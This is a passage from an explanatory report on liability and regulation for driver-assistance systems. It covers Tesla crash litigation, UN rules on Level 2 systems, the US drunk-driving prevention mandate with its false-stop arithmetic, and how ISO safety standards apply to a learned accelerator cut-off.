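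The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has suggested that when compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages should perhaps be no higher.

| Possible result on appeal | Punitive damages | Total for Tesla to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Constitutional limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
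| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | None | None |

Tesla also compares the $200 million punitive award with the federal civil penalty of about $21,000 for one unlawful vehicle. The comparison is selective, because a design defect affects every car of the model. As the Chamber acknowledges, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations is $105 million, about half of the award.

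Florida's legislature considered Senate Bill 1616, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### The crash in Katy

At about 8 pm on 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 was travelling along Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street in Katy with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at a junction where drivers must turn right. The car went straight, crossed a driveway and broke through the front wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was on.

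The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that he was partly right. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, states that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system. He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was doing more than 70 mph when it crashed.

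The news coverage went slightly further than the evidence. According to the headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026), a human was steering, but the NTSB mentions only the accelerator and does not say whether Butler or the software was steering. It also does not explain why he pressed the pedal. He may have done it deliberately or mistaken it for the brake. The sheriff's office found no sign of a mechanical fault and said that he was not intoxicated.

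Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and Butler within a week, seeking more than $1 million plus punitive damages. They blame a defective driver assistance design and rely on the same argument that succeeded in Florida, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*.

The argument will be harder to make in Katy. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving for use on ordinary streets, so the family can't simply argue that the system was used on the wrong kind of road. A camera that checks whether the driver is looking ahead does little to stop the driver from pressing the accelerator to the floor. Texas law also requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer design was feasible and would have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk. The most obvious such design would limit acceleration when the car detects that the road is about to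 end.

Tesla already has a similar feature, Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, which can reduce motor torque when the car detects an object directly ahead, but only below about 10 mph. It would not have helped if Butler was driving at the 30 mph limit when he floored the pedal. Tesla's Speed Limit Mode lets an owner set a maximum speed, but no lower than 50 mph, and the owner has to turn it on in advance.

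These features help the family show that Tesla can use software to limit the car's response to the accelerator, but not that doing so would be safe at higher speeds. A car accelerating at an average of 4 metres per second squared takes about 4.5 seconds and 100 metres to go from 30 to 70 mph. A pedal-error system has much less time in a parking bay, where it may need to act within a metre. But drivers also floor the accelerator to join a motorway or escape danger, and the software would have to recognise those situations within the same few seconds.

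### Criminal charges against drivers who blame the system

American prosecutors have charged drivers whose cars were partly driving themselves. In Los Angeles, Kevin Aziz Riad faced two counts of vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, with Autopilot on, ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023. In Arizona, the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Korean courts have been much harsher with drivers who blamed sudden acceleration, although those drivers had no automated system to supervise.

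Both American defendants gave up a trial, so neither case established how far a driver can use reliance on the system as a defence. That defence is difficult at Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Reliance might still reduce the driver's blame, for example if the maker's advertising had encouraged the mistake.

In a crash like the one in Katy, the driver's reason for pressing the accelerator may be decisive. A pedal reading of 100 per cent is consistent with both a deliberate press and a mistaken one. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, meaning that the driver was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarded it. Flooring the accelerator for fun on a residential street probably meets that definition, but probably not if the driver sincerely mistook it for the brake. In that case, a lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide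 might be possible.

A criminal court also must either convict or acquit the driver, so it cannot divide the blame as the Miami jury did. Even if the driver is convicted, the victim's family can still argue in a civil case that the carmaker was partly responsible.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets rules for Level 2 systems in countries that use type approval. It entered into force in September 2024 and does not apply in the United States. It treats the accelerator much as Tesla does. If the driver presses the pedal hard enough to accelerate more than the system would, the driver's input "shall override" the system's speed control. Afterwards the system resumes within its current maximum speed, as McGee's cruise control would have done.

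The car must have emergency braking, and an active assistance system may not deactivate or suppress it. The approval authority would therefore have to consider, before the car went on sale, the disputed question of whether Autopilot's design left McGee without emergency braking.

Under UN Regulation 152, the driver can still cancel emergency braking, for example by flooring the accelerator as Butler did. McGee pressed the pedal no more than 20 per cent, so a maker would find it harder to justify a system that treated his press as a command not to brake. But neither regulation clearly required a car to brake for the side of a parked vehicle at the end of a road.

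Regulation 171 is stricter about attention. The system must monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, it must prompt the driver to look at the road after at most five seconds of looking away, and escalate with a sound or vibration within another three. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must eventually stop itself.

At 62 mph a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds and 220 metres in eight. Whether these rules would have helped at Key Largo depends on how long McGee had been looking down. If he had been searching for his phone for ten seconds, he would have received a warning in time to brake, but if he had looked down for only four, he would have received none.

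The regulation also penalizes repeat offenders, but mildly. If the car has to begin more than one of these emergency stops because the driver keeps failing to respond, the system must become unavailable until the driver next starts the car. McGee had already learned to get around that kind of lockout. The regulation also requires "effective measures" against foreseeable misuse, so an authority could ask for more, but it sets no minimum lockout of a day or a week.

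### When a car should overrule the accelerator

No American standard requires a car to overrule a driver who is pressing the accelerator. FMVSS 127 will not change this, because none of its tests covers a driver who keeps accelerating after the warning. It also does not forbid designing a car to overrule the driver, so a plaintiff can propose that design without conflicting with federal law.

The case for a duty to overrule the driver is strongest when the driver's input is weak and the evidence of danger is strong. McGee's foot was resting lightly on the pedal, he was looking at the floor, and the road was about to end. A car with a driver-facing camera could combine those facts, and it would not need to brake hard. A car slowing at 3 metres per second squared, the most that the EU allows an intelligent speed limiter, needs about 128 metres to stop from 62 mph, so it would have stopped in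 time if it had started slowing at 160 metres.

Gentle braking also does less harm when it is a mistake, because the driver behind has longer to react and the car's own driver can cancel it by pressing the accelerator harder. But it has to start earlier, when it is harder to predict whether the driver will turn or stop, so more of the interventions would be unnecessary.

The Katy crash is more difficult because the usual rule, that a harder press shows a clearer intention, fails if the driver has confused the pedals. Near the end of a street, a car could hold back the extra power until the driver released the accelerator and pressed it again. A driver who meant to accelerate could do that in under a second, but a driver who believed the brake had failed might also do it by pumping the pedal.

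## The US mandate for cars that stop impaired people from driving

A car could also block someone from driving because of their condition, regardless of how they use the pedals. In November 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new passenger vehicles that stops drunk or otherwise impaired people from driving. Five years later NHTSA has not proposed a standard, so carmakers do not yet have to install it.

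Crashes in which at least one driver was at or above the usual legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in the US in 2023, about 30 per cent of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). NHTSA estimates that alcohol was a cause of 94 per cent of such crashes.

### What Section 24220 requires

The mandate is in Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law, a section its supporters call the HALT Drunk Driving Act. It allows systems that monitor how someone drives for signs of impairment, systems that detect whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration is 0.08 per cent or more, and systems that do both. Utah's legal limit is 0.05 per cent, so a car that checked only for 0.08 would let a driver at 0.06 commit a crime by driving there.

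Whichever kind NHTSA chooses, the system must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". Those words cover both a car that will not start and one that drives only slowly. CBT News' *NHTSA’s controversial ‘Kill Switch’ mandate lives on despite missed deadline, repeal effort* notes that NHTSA has not proposed which it would require. The definition does not specify what the system should do if it detects impairment at 70 mph, or whether the driver may override it.

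Detection must also be "passive". NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice asking the public for information, takes this to mean the system works without direct action from the people in the car. That rules out the breath-test interlocks that courts impose on convicted drunk drivers.

The deadline for a final rule was 15 November 2024, but NHTSA has to issue one only if it is objective, practicable and needed for safety, the usual Safety Act criteria. If no standard can yet meet them, the statute allows up to three more years, until 15 November 2027, and requires NHTSA to report to Congress at least once a year with the reasons and an expected timeline. If there is still no rule after ten years, NHTSA must explain what prevented it and recommend what Congress should do. These provisions don't penalise NHTSA for being late or bring a standard into force by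 default. A safety group could ask a court to order NHTSA to act, but the agency would probably answer that the technology isn't ready, and judges tend to defer to agencies on such questions.

Two of the law's sponsors, Representative Debbie Dingell and Senator Ben Ray Luján, complained in September 2025 that NHTSA's first report had left out the timeline (Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2025)). The February 2026 report has a heading for the timeline but no dates under it. Carmakers would get two to three years to comply with a final rule, according to the Independent Institute's *Will the New Impaired Driver Monitoring Requirement Jeopardize Privacy?*. Even a rule issued on the last permitted day would therefore not apply to new cars until late 2029 or 2030.

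Whether a standard is practicable depends partly on whether the public will accept it. NHTSA cites an appeals court ruling that a safety system could hardly be practicable if it "so annoyed motorists that they deactivated it". Under an earlier US requirement, many 1974 models would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, and drivers hated this so much that Congress ended the requirement the same year. Federal law would let owners disable an impairment system themselves.

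### How a car could detect drink

The most developed alcohol sensors come from the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), a research partnership that NHTSA and the car industry began in 2008. The breath version draws in cabin air and measures how much infrared light the alcohol and carbon dioxide in it absorb. The carbon dioxide reading indicates how diluted the breath is. According to the Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready*, the sensors sit above the steering column and in the driver's door to pick up the driver's breath and not the passengers', which matters most when a sober driver is taking drunk friends home.

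According to NHTSA, no car in production can passively measure whether a driver's blood alcohol concentration is at or above 0.08%. Some states are testing a breath sensor in government vehicles, but it is not passive because the driver has to breathe towards it. A touch sensor would shine infrared light from the ignition switch or steering wheel into the driver's finger and analyse the light that is reflected back.

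Camera systems infer impairment from gaze, eyelid movements and facial features. A developer can train a classifier on recordings of people before and after drinking, and add data on lane drift, steering corrections, speed variation and time of day. More inputs should make the result more reliable, but NHTSA found little data on which combination works best, and few makers had published their algorithms in detail.

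A tired driver's eyelids may droop like a drunk driver's. Confusing the two matters because a loud warning may rouse a drowsy driver but cannot sober up a drunk one. Sunglasses or a hat can hide the eyes from the camera. If a driver assistance system is steering, it keeps the car in its lane, so the car won't weave in a way that might reveal a drunk driver. NHTSA also asked whether eyelid twitching, which stress can cause, might trigger false alarms, and how a system could treat people with disabilities fairly.

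The learned systems are also harder to regulate. A carmaker must be able to know in advance whether its car will pass a federal test. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, so that every car can get the same test, but nobody has an equally repeatable way to imitate a drunk person's face and driving.

### Refusing to start or stopping on the road

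If the system detects alcohol before the car moves, it can keep the car out of gear. Nissan built a concept car around 2007 that did this when sensors in the gear knob and front seats detected alcohol. According to NHTSA, preventing or limiting movement at this stage is likely to be effective.

A driver can set off just below the legal alcohol limit and exceed it on the way home, as the body absorbs the last drink. A system that looks for weaving can detect it only once the car is moving. Methods that rely on driving behaviour therefore tend to detect impairment too late for the safest response, which is to keep the car from setting off.

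Toyota announced in 2007 that it was developing a car that would slow to a halt if the steering was abnormal or the driver's pupils were out of focus. It hoped to sell the system by the end of 2009, but NHTSA did not know what happened to the system. NHTSA warned in 2026 that stopping a car in its lane could have "significant unintended consequences". A driver 150 metres behind at 65 mph would reach a stationary car in about five seconds, or a car moving at 25 mph in a little over eight.

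Pulling over is safer, and some Volkswagens in Europe can do it automatically. If the driver stops responding, the car sounds an alarm and taps the brakes, then steers to the lane furthest from traffic and stops. That works for someone who has fainted, but a drunk driver may still be steering when the car tries to pull over, and may steer against it.

### How many sober drivers would it stop?

Drunk driving, like pedal error, is rare enough that even a very accurate system can stop many people by mistake. In a hypothetical million trips, 5,000 drivers are impaired. A system that catches 99 per cent of the impaired drivers and wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of the others would stop 4,950 impaired drivers and 995 unimpaired ones, so about one stop in six would be a mistake.

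By NHTSA's own figures, about one driving trip in 1,800 involves an alcohol-impaired driver, compared with one in 200 in the example. The agency uses estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. The table applies the same two error rates to both frequencies.

| | Invented example | NHTSA's figures |
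|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1 million | 227 billion |
| Trips with an impaired driver | 5,000 | 127 million |
| Impaired drivers stopped | 4,950 | 126 million |
| Impaired drivers missed | 50 | 1.3 million |
| Sober drivers stopped | 995 | 227 million |
| Share of stops that are wrong | 17% | 64% |

Based on NHTSA's figures, nearly two in three stops would be mistakes. The estimate of impaired driving relies on self-reports, so it may well be too low. If the true number were five times as high, about one in four stops would be a mistake.

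NHTSA told Congress that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed. It did not show how it calculated this range, which looks too low. An error on one trip in a thousand would mean about 227 million errors a year, and even 99.99 per cent accuracy would leave about 23 million. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to be close to 99.9 per cent accurate.

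A single error rate is too pessimistic for breath and touch sensors, however. Most sober drivers have had nothing to drink, so their readings should be far below 0.08, and most errors should occur among people near the limit. Cameras don't have this margin, because many people with no alcohol in their blood are tired and can look impaired.

A camera system would be more accurate if it also used the time of day. If one driver in 20 is impaired late on a Saturday night, only about one stop in 50 would be wrong at the error rates in the table. But a model that counts night driving as evidence of impairment would also stop more sober people, such as nurses driving home from late shifts. If the car then offered every driver it flagged a breath test as a second test, and that test wrongly failed only 1 per cent of sober people, the 227 million wrongful stops would fall to about 2.3 million. Section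 24220 requires passive detection but does not mention a second test, so it is unclear whether NHTSA could allow one.

Even 227 million wrongful stops might not be too many. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year, according to MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law*. At 10,000 lives, there would be about 22,700 wrongful stops for each life saved. NHTSA puts the cost to society of a road death at about $14.1 million, so the benefit would outweigh the stops if they cost less than about $620 each on average. A late arrival or a taxi fare usually costs much less. But if one wrongful stop in 22,700 killed someone, the system would save no lives overall. That seems unlikely if the system keeps a car from leaving a driveway, but quite possible if it halts a car on a motorway.

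Public acceptance is a bigger problem. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly stopped about once a year, and many people would probably disable the system after the first time.

### The "kill switch" dispute

The statute defines the technology as a system that detects impairment and then prevents or limits driving. The definition gives no role to the police or any other official. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and the Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that the law empowers the government to disable cars remotely. The definition does not support that claim, and the Reason Foundation, which opposes the mandate, says that nobody is designing the technology to work by remote control.

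The nickname "kill switch" is fair in one respect, because under the law a car could mistakenly stop its sober owner from driving. That risk is the main objection in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026). The owner would also get no hearing before being stopped, and some members of Congress have raised concerns about due process as well as privacy.

The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) says the law doesn't authorise anyone to collect, store or sell drivers' data, but the definition doesn't forbid it either. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* notes that carmakers have already sold driving data without their customers' knowledge, and that some drivers' insurance premiums rose as a result. Justin Brookman, Consumer Reports' privacy director, wants the sensors to collect only what they need and keep it in the car. Even then, a stored reading of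 0.12 would be useful to a prosecutor. A future standard could limit what the car records, and NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must solve before proposing one.

Emergencies are a harder objection to answer, because better sensors do not help. A person who has drunk too much may still be right to drive away from a wildfire or an attacker. An override would let them leave, but any drunk driver could also use it by faking an emergency. A short emergency mode with a low top speed might be a tolerable compromise, although it would do little for someone escaping a fast-moving fire.

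Safety groups reply that drunk driving kills more than 30 people a day and that the remedy is cheap. MADD estimates that adding detection to an existing driver camera would cost a few dollars per car, and that the breath system would cost $150 to $200 at first. It also says the technology already exists. Carmakers received the breath sensor's design package in 2025, and the supplier Smart Eye has announced that two Japanese models will have its camera-based alcohol detection in 2028. These are real products or close to it, but Smart Eye's announcement doesn't show that its system has a low error rate.

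The estimate of 10,000 lives is also optimistic. There were 12,429 deaths in 2023, and alcohol was a cause in 94 per cent of the crashes, so the technology would have to prevent about 86 per cent of the deaths that alcohol caused. To do that, it could fail to detect only a few impaired drivers, and few systems could be disabled. It would also take decades for every older car to leave the road.

The Reason Foundation would rather enforce the use of interlocks by people with drunk-driving convictions. Interlocks cost less than $4 a day and, like court-ordered speed limiters, restrict only people with a record of dangerous driving. Many offenders never install them, so better enforcement would help, but it would do nothing about drivers the police have never caught.

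Congress has so far kept the mandate. In November 2023 the House voted 229 to 201 against an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie to defund it, according to The Federalist (2023). A second Massie amendment, which would have barred spending on Section 24220, failed by a wider margin on 22 January 2026, 164 to 268 (House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026)). Carscoops reports that 57 Republicans voted against it. The vote left NHTSA free to keep working on a rule but did not speed up the process.

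Opponents have since done better in committee. On 4 June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a transport spending bill that would block funds for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), though the committee's approval does not make the bill law. Representatives Scott Perry, Chip Roy and Eric Burlison have each proposed repealing Section 24220. Burlison (2026) drafted his repeal as an amendment to the long-term highway bill. Congress had not finished that bill by November and expects to take it up again in 2027, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Congress may therefore resume the debate over repeal in the same year that NHTSA's extended deadline expires.

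### If the car strands a sober driver

According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, courts have yet to develop the law on liability for technology that stops impaired people from driving. Lawyers can only reason from ordinary product liability law.

A sober driver who merely misses a flight probably has no product liability claim, because such claims generally do not cover purely financial losses. The driver might have a warranty or consumer protection claim, like the Honda owners who complained of false braking.

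The case is different if someone is injured. Suppose a nurse is driving home after a night shift, sober but tired. The camera system mistakes her drooping eyelids for drunkenness and stops the car in the middle lane of a motorway, where a lorry hits it. She could argue that the design was defective because the car should have moved to the hard shoulder or slowed down gradually. The maker could reply that the system saves many more people than it hurts, but that doesn't explain why the car had to stop in a live lane. The maker also couldn't easily call the danger unforeseeable, since NHTSA warned about it in 2026.

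The maker's better argument is that the system was right about the nurse's impairment. NHTSA reads "impairment" in the statute as covering more than alcohol, and a nurse who can barely keep her eyes open may be unfit to drive. A jury could reduce her damages for that reason and still find that the car responded badly. The lorry driver may also be partly at fault.

A refusal to start is easier for the maker to defend. Any car can fail to start, and a stranded driver can usually call for help. A driver's claim against the maker would be stronger if the car refused to start in a remote place in winter and offered no second test or emergency mode.

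A future federal standard could change the outcome. If it required cars to stop in a particular way, it might preempt a claim that they should have done something else. If it only set how accurately cars must detect impairment and let makers choose the response, the nurse's claim would probably survive. A maker that installs the technology voluntarily in 2028 will have no such standard to rely on. Suing NHTSA over a badly written standard would probably fail, because the federal government is generally immune from claims about its policy choices.

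### If the system misses a drunk driver

The drunk driver is liable first, even if the sensor let the car start, because the legal limit applies to the driver regardless of what the sensor detects. But many drunk drivers have too little insurance to pay for a death or a serious injury, so the victim may also sue the carmaker.

Missing one drunk driver does not prove that a system is defective, since one that catches 99 per cent of them lets one in a hundred through even when it works as designed. In most states, a person injured by a driver the system missed would need to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have caught that driver. The best evidence might be an internal document showing that the maker raised the detection threshold to reduce complaints from sober customers, knowing how many more drunk drivers would get through. The maker could answer that a lower threshold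 would have stranded more sober people. If the victim won, a jury could divide the fault, as the *Benavides* jury did, and would probably assign most of it to the driver.

A victim could also sue the maker of a car that has no detection system. *Varela*, the Arizona case about a Jeep without automatic braking, suggests that the lack of a federal rule would not block the claim. But the victim would have to prove that a workable system existed when the maker built the car, and NHTSA's statement that nobody sells an accurate passive system is strong evidence for the maker. That defence will weaken if the cars due in 2028 perform well.

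As in *Benavides*, the victim would also need the car's data. If the car deletes each reading immediately, as privacy advocates might prefer, nobody may be able to tell whether the system misread the driver, had a fault or was switched off. The nurse would have the same problem. Storing a few minutes of readings in the car, and releasing them only to the driver or under a court order, would preserve most of the evidence without building a record of everyone's drinking. But a prosecutor could also obtain those readings through a court order.

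## A learned accelerator cut-off taken through the safety standards

Regulators have mostly let carmakers decide when a car may overrule its driver. Engineers usually make that decision with the help of voluntary standards, and their records can become evidence after a crash. In the hypothetical power cut at a junction, a learned classifier mistakes a deliberate press of the accelerator for a pedal error. This is a hard test of those standards because it can happen without anything in the car breaking.

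ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in a car's electronics, ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on machine learning. None of the three sets a maximum number of unwanted power cuts.

### Rating the danger

*ISO 26262 for Control Design for AVs* (2018) describes how engineers following ISO 26262 first define the system, then analyse its hazards, and then write safety requirements for the hardware and software. For an accelerator cut-off, the hazard is losing drive power while the car crosses traffic.

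Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the three scales on which engineers rate each hazard. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). *Exposure* is the likelihood of being in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E0 to E4. *Controllability* is how easily the driver can prevent the harm, from C0 to C3 (difficult or impossible).

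Suppose the approaching car is travelling at 80 km/h and is 40 metres away when its driver could first notice that the other car has lost power. If that driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the approaching car will still hit the other car in the side at about 56 km/h, which justifies a rating of S3. A rating of C3 applies when fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, which seems likely for a driver who has two seconds to respond and no reason to expect the cut.

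For hazards rated S3, Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives these results:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | B | C | D |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

The letters are *Automotive Safety Integrity Levels* (ASILs), and D requires the most rigorous work. QM means ordinary quality management is enough. With ratings of S3 and C3, the power cut is ASIL D at E4, ASIL C at E3 and ASIL B at E2.

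The exposure rating depends on whether engineers measure the share of driving time or count how often the situation arises. A driver who spends four seconds crossing a main road during an hour's journey is exposed for about 0.1 per cent of the time, and anything below 1 per cent points to E2. But the same driver crosses a main road on almost every trip, which points to E4. The share of time is the better measure for a fault that occurs at a random moment, while the number of crossings is better for a fault that stays hidden until the driver presses the accelerator hard, such as a corrupted value in the classifier's memory. Since hard presses are common when pulling out into traffic, E4 and ASIL D are the safer ratings. A maker that chose E2 would have to justify its counting method to defend a much less rigorous process.

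Engineers can build on earlier work. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) gives example ratings for systems that control a car's motion. Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020) assessed the accelerator controls of electric vehicles for NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*.

An ASIL sets how carefully engineers must work but doesn't set a maximum error rate for a classifier. For ASIL D hardware, the usual target is less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours, but the standard has no equivalent figure for software.

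Engineers would normally give a much lower rating to a failure to cut the power, because the driver's mistake creates that danger and a car whose pedal-error system has failed is about as safe as one that never had it. ISO 26262 therefore favours designs that let the driver accelerate, whereas UN Regulation 175 tests only whether the car limits acceleration. A maker that sells the system in Europe or Japan has to reconcile the two.

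### A limiter around the classifier

Engineers derive a *safety goal* from the hazard. For this car, the goal might be that the system must not cut power for more than half a second unless an obstacle is within 1.5 metres.

Limiting the power loss to half a second makes a large difference. Suppose the car has to travel 12 metres to clear the main road and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. The crossing normally takes 2.8 seconds. If the power fails for two seconds, starting one second after the car sets off, the crossing takes 4 seconds, and an approaching car at 80 km/h gets 26 metres closer than the driver had planned for. If the power fails for only half a second, the approaching car gets 7 metres closer. That could still cause a crash, but a driver who had left a sensible gap would probably avoid one.

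Neural networks are hard to develop to ASIL D. Engineers usually trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but a network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of trained parameters that no reviewer can trace in that way. ISO 26262 lets engineers avoid the problem by assigning the ASIL D requirement to a simpler, independent component and developing the rest under ordinary quality management.

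The simpler component could be a limiter, a short program on its own processor. When the classifier requests a power cut, the limiter allows it only if the car is moving at less than 10 km/h and an ultrasonic sensor detects an object within 1.5 metres. It restores power within half a second after the sensor stops detecting the object. At an open junction there is no such object, so the driver keeps power even if the classifier wrongly requests a cut.

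The limiter also has to fail safely. An ordinary throttle does this by cutting the power when a fault occurs, but here the cut is itself the hazard. Leaving the power on creates the opposite risk, that the car accelerates by itself. A good design would let the limiter restore no more torque than the driver requests with the pedal.

The limiter must also be independent of the classifier. If they shared a sensor or a power supply, one fault could make both fail, much as a single converter could corrupt both of the Camry's accelerator signals in the Toyota cases.

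The limiter would also block the accelerator cut-off when a driver presses the wrong pedal three metres from a wall, even if the classifier had correctly identified the error. The car could still pass the main tests of Regulation 175, which use closer obstacles.

### When nothing is broken

A classifier can misread the driver even when its processor, sensors and code all work properly. ISO 26262 does not cover this kind of error. It falls under ISO 21448, the standard on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from an inadequate specification or inadequate performance.

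The standard's 2019 forerunner was intended especially for emergency systems that intervene momentarily, such as automatic braking, according to ANSI, the US standards body. The current edition excludes existing functions for which engineers have well-established methods, such as stability control and airbags (ISO (2022)). A learned pedal-error classifier is too new to qualify for that exclusion.

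Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, which are circumstances that lead a working system to do something dangerous. Several arise when a driver joins or crosses a busy road. The driver waits with a foot on the brake, sees a gap and moves quickly to the accelerator, which can produce the same sensor readings as a pedal error. A van waiting on the opposite side may register as an obstacle. Thick boots, a steep slope or a habit of braking with the left foot could make the pedal pattern even more unusual.

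Once engineers know about such a condition, they can collect data on it or restrict the system. Conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Analysis alone cannot rule them out, so the maker also needs to test the system over a long distance in ordinary traffic. The distance required depends on how many unwanted accelerator cuts the maker is prepared to accept.

### Setting a target for unwanted cuts

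ISO 21448 leaves that number to the maker. In an invented example, a maker expects to have a million cars on the road, each driving 12,000 km a year, and decides to tolerate at most one serious injury from unwanted accelerator cuts in ten years, or one per 120 billion km.

Most unwanted cuts would injure nobody. If one in 100 happens in the path of traffic, one in ten of those leads to a collision, and half of the collisions cause a serious injury, then one in 2,000 unwanted cuts (100 × 10 × 2) causes a serious injury. Under those assumptions, the maker can accept one unwanted cut per 60 million km.

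If the true rate were one unwanted cut per 60 million km, the probability of driving *d* million km without any would be e^(−*d*/60). This falls to 5 per cent at about 180 million km. If the classifier makes no unwanted cuts in a test of that distance, the maker can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the target. If it makes one, the distance needed rises to about 285 million km.

A hundred test cars each driving 500 km a day would take almost ten years to cover 180 million km. The maker could instead run the classifier in 100,000 customers' cars in shadow mode, where it cannot cut the power. Those cars would cover the distance in about 55 days. Wrong decisions to cut the power would usually be easy to identify, because the driver would have accelerated as intended without hitting anything.

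Changing the classifier would make the old result unreliable, but the maker could store the sensor data from around each hard press and run the new version on it. If drivers press hard near an obstacle once every 100 km on average, 180 million km contains 1.8 million such presses. The target becomes one misfire in 600,000 presses, so a classifier that misfires on 0.1 per cent of presses does so 600 times too often.

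A limiter could close that gap. If it wrongly allowed one in every 1,000 of the classifier's mistaken cuts, the combined rate would be one in a million, which is better than the target. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the limiter and the classifier make their mistakes independently. Both could easily be wrong when a driver accelerates hard to pull out around a van parked 1.2 metres ahead.

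The result is also only as reliable as the assumptions about injuries. Hard presses are especially common where drivers join or cross traffic, so one unwanted cut in ten, rather than one in 100, might happen in another vehicle's path. The test distance would then be 1.8 billion km. The calculation is still useful because the maker has to write down guesses that other people can check.

### The data behind the classifier

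ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles (ISO (2024)). It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full ISO standard. It focuses on machine learning and describes properties that a maker can use to argue that an AI system is safe (ISO (2024)). A draft also covered the choice of metrics and thresholds, system architecture and data (ISO (2024)).

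According to LHP Engineering Solutions, a consultancy, ISO/PAS 8800 describes five sets of data. Engineers use one to train the model, one to compare versions and one to test the chosen version. The other two come from the car's normal operation and from monitoring after release. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the specification to a system that detects objects.

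It is harder to train a system to recognise pedal errors than objects. A person can label a pedestrian in a photograph, but cannot be certain from a pedal reading which pedal the driver meant to press. Real errors are also rare, so the maker may have to ask volunteers to stamp on the accelerator on a test track. Volunteers following instructions may move their feet differently from a panicking driver.

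If presses by the same driver appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier may learn that driver's habits and seem more accurate than it is. Engineers should therefore keep each driver's presses in one set. They should also report error rates separately for groups such as older drivers and people with disabilities, because a good average could hide frequent errors in one group.

Robustness testing checks whether small changes in the input alter the classifier's output. Engineers might add noise to the pedal signal, delay a camera image by a tenth of a second or cover part of a parking sensor with dirt. If a tiny change makes the classifier label an ordinary press as a pedal error, it is probably using a pattern that won't be reliable on the road.

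### New editions

ISO is revising both of the older standards. The third edition of ISO 26262 will replace the 2018 edition. Work on the part about safety management began in October 2024 (DIN, *ISO/DIS 26262-2*), and ISO put a draft of the part on supporting processes to a vote in October 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) anticipated publication in 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence. The revision of ISO 21448 is less advanced and was still a working draft in July 2026 (ISO).

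A carmaker designing the cut-off in December 2026 would therefore still use the 2018 and 2022 editions. After a crash, the edition in force when engineers designed the car is the fairest benchmark, but a plaintiff may cite published drafts as evidence that the industry already knew about a problem.

### Putting the argument in one place

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, explains what a safety case should contain for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, one of the experts who testified against Toyota, led the drafting. A pedal-error system is outside the standard's main scope, but a maker can use the same method.

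For the cut-off, the top claim might be that unwanted power cuts do not create an unreasonable risk. The maker would then support it with narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault cannot cut the power for more than half a second at an open junction | ISO 26262 analysis, and tests with deliberate faults | A fault that disables both classifier and limiter |
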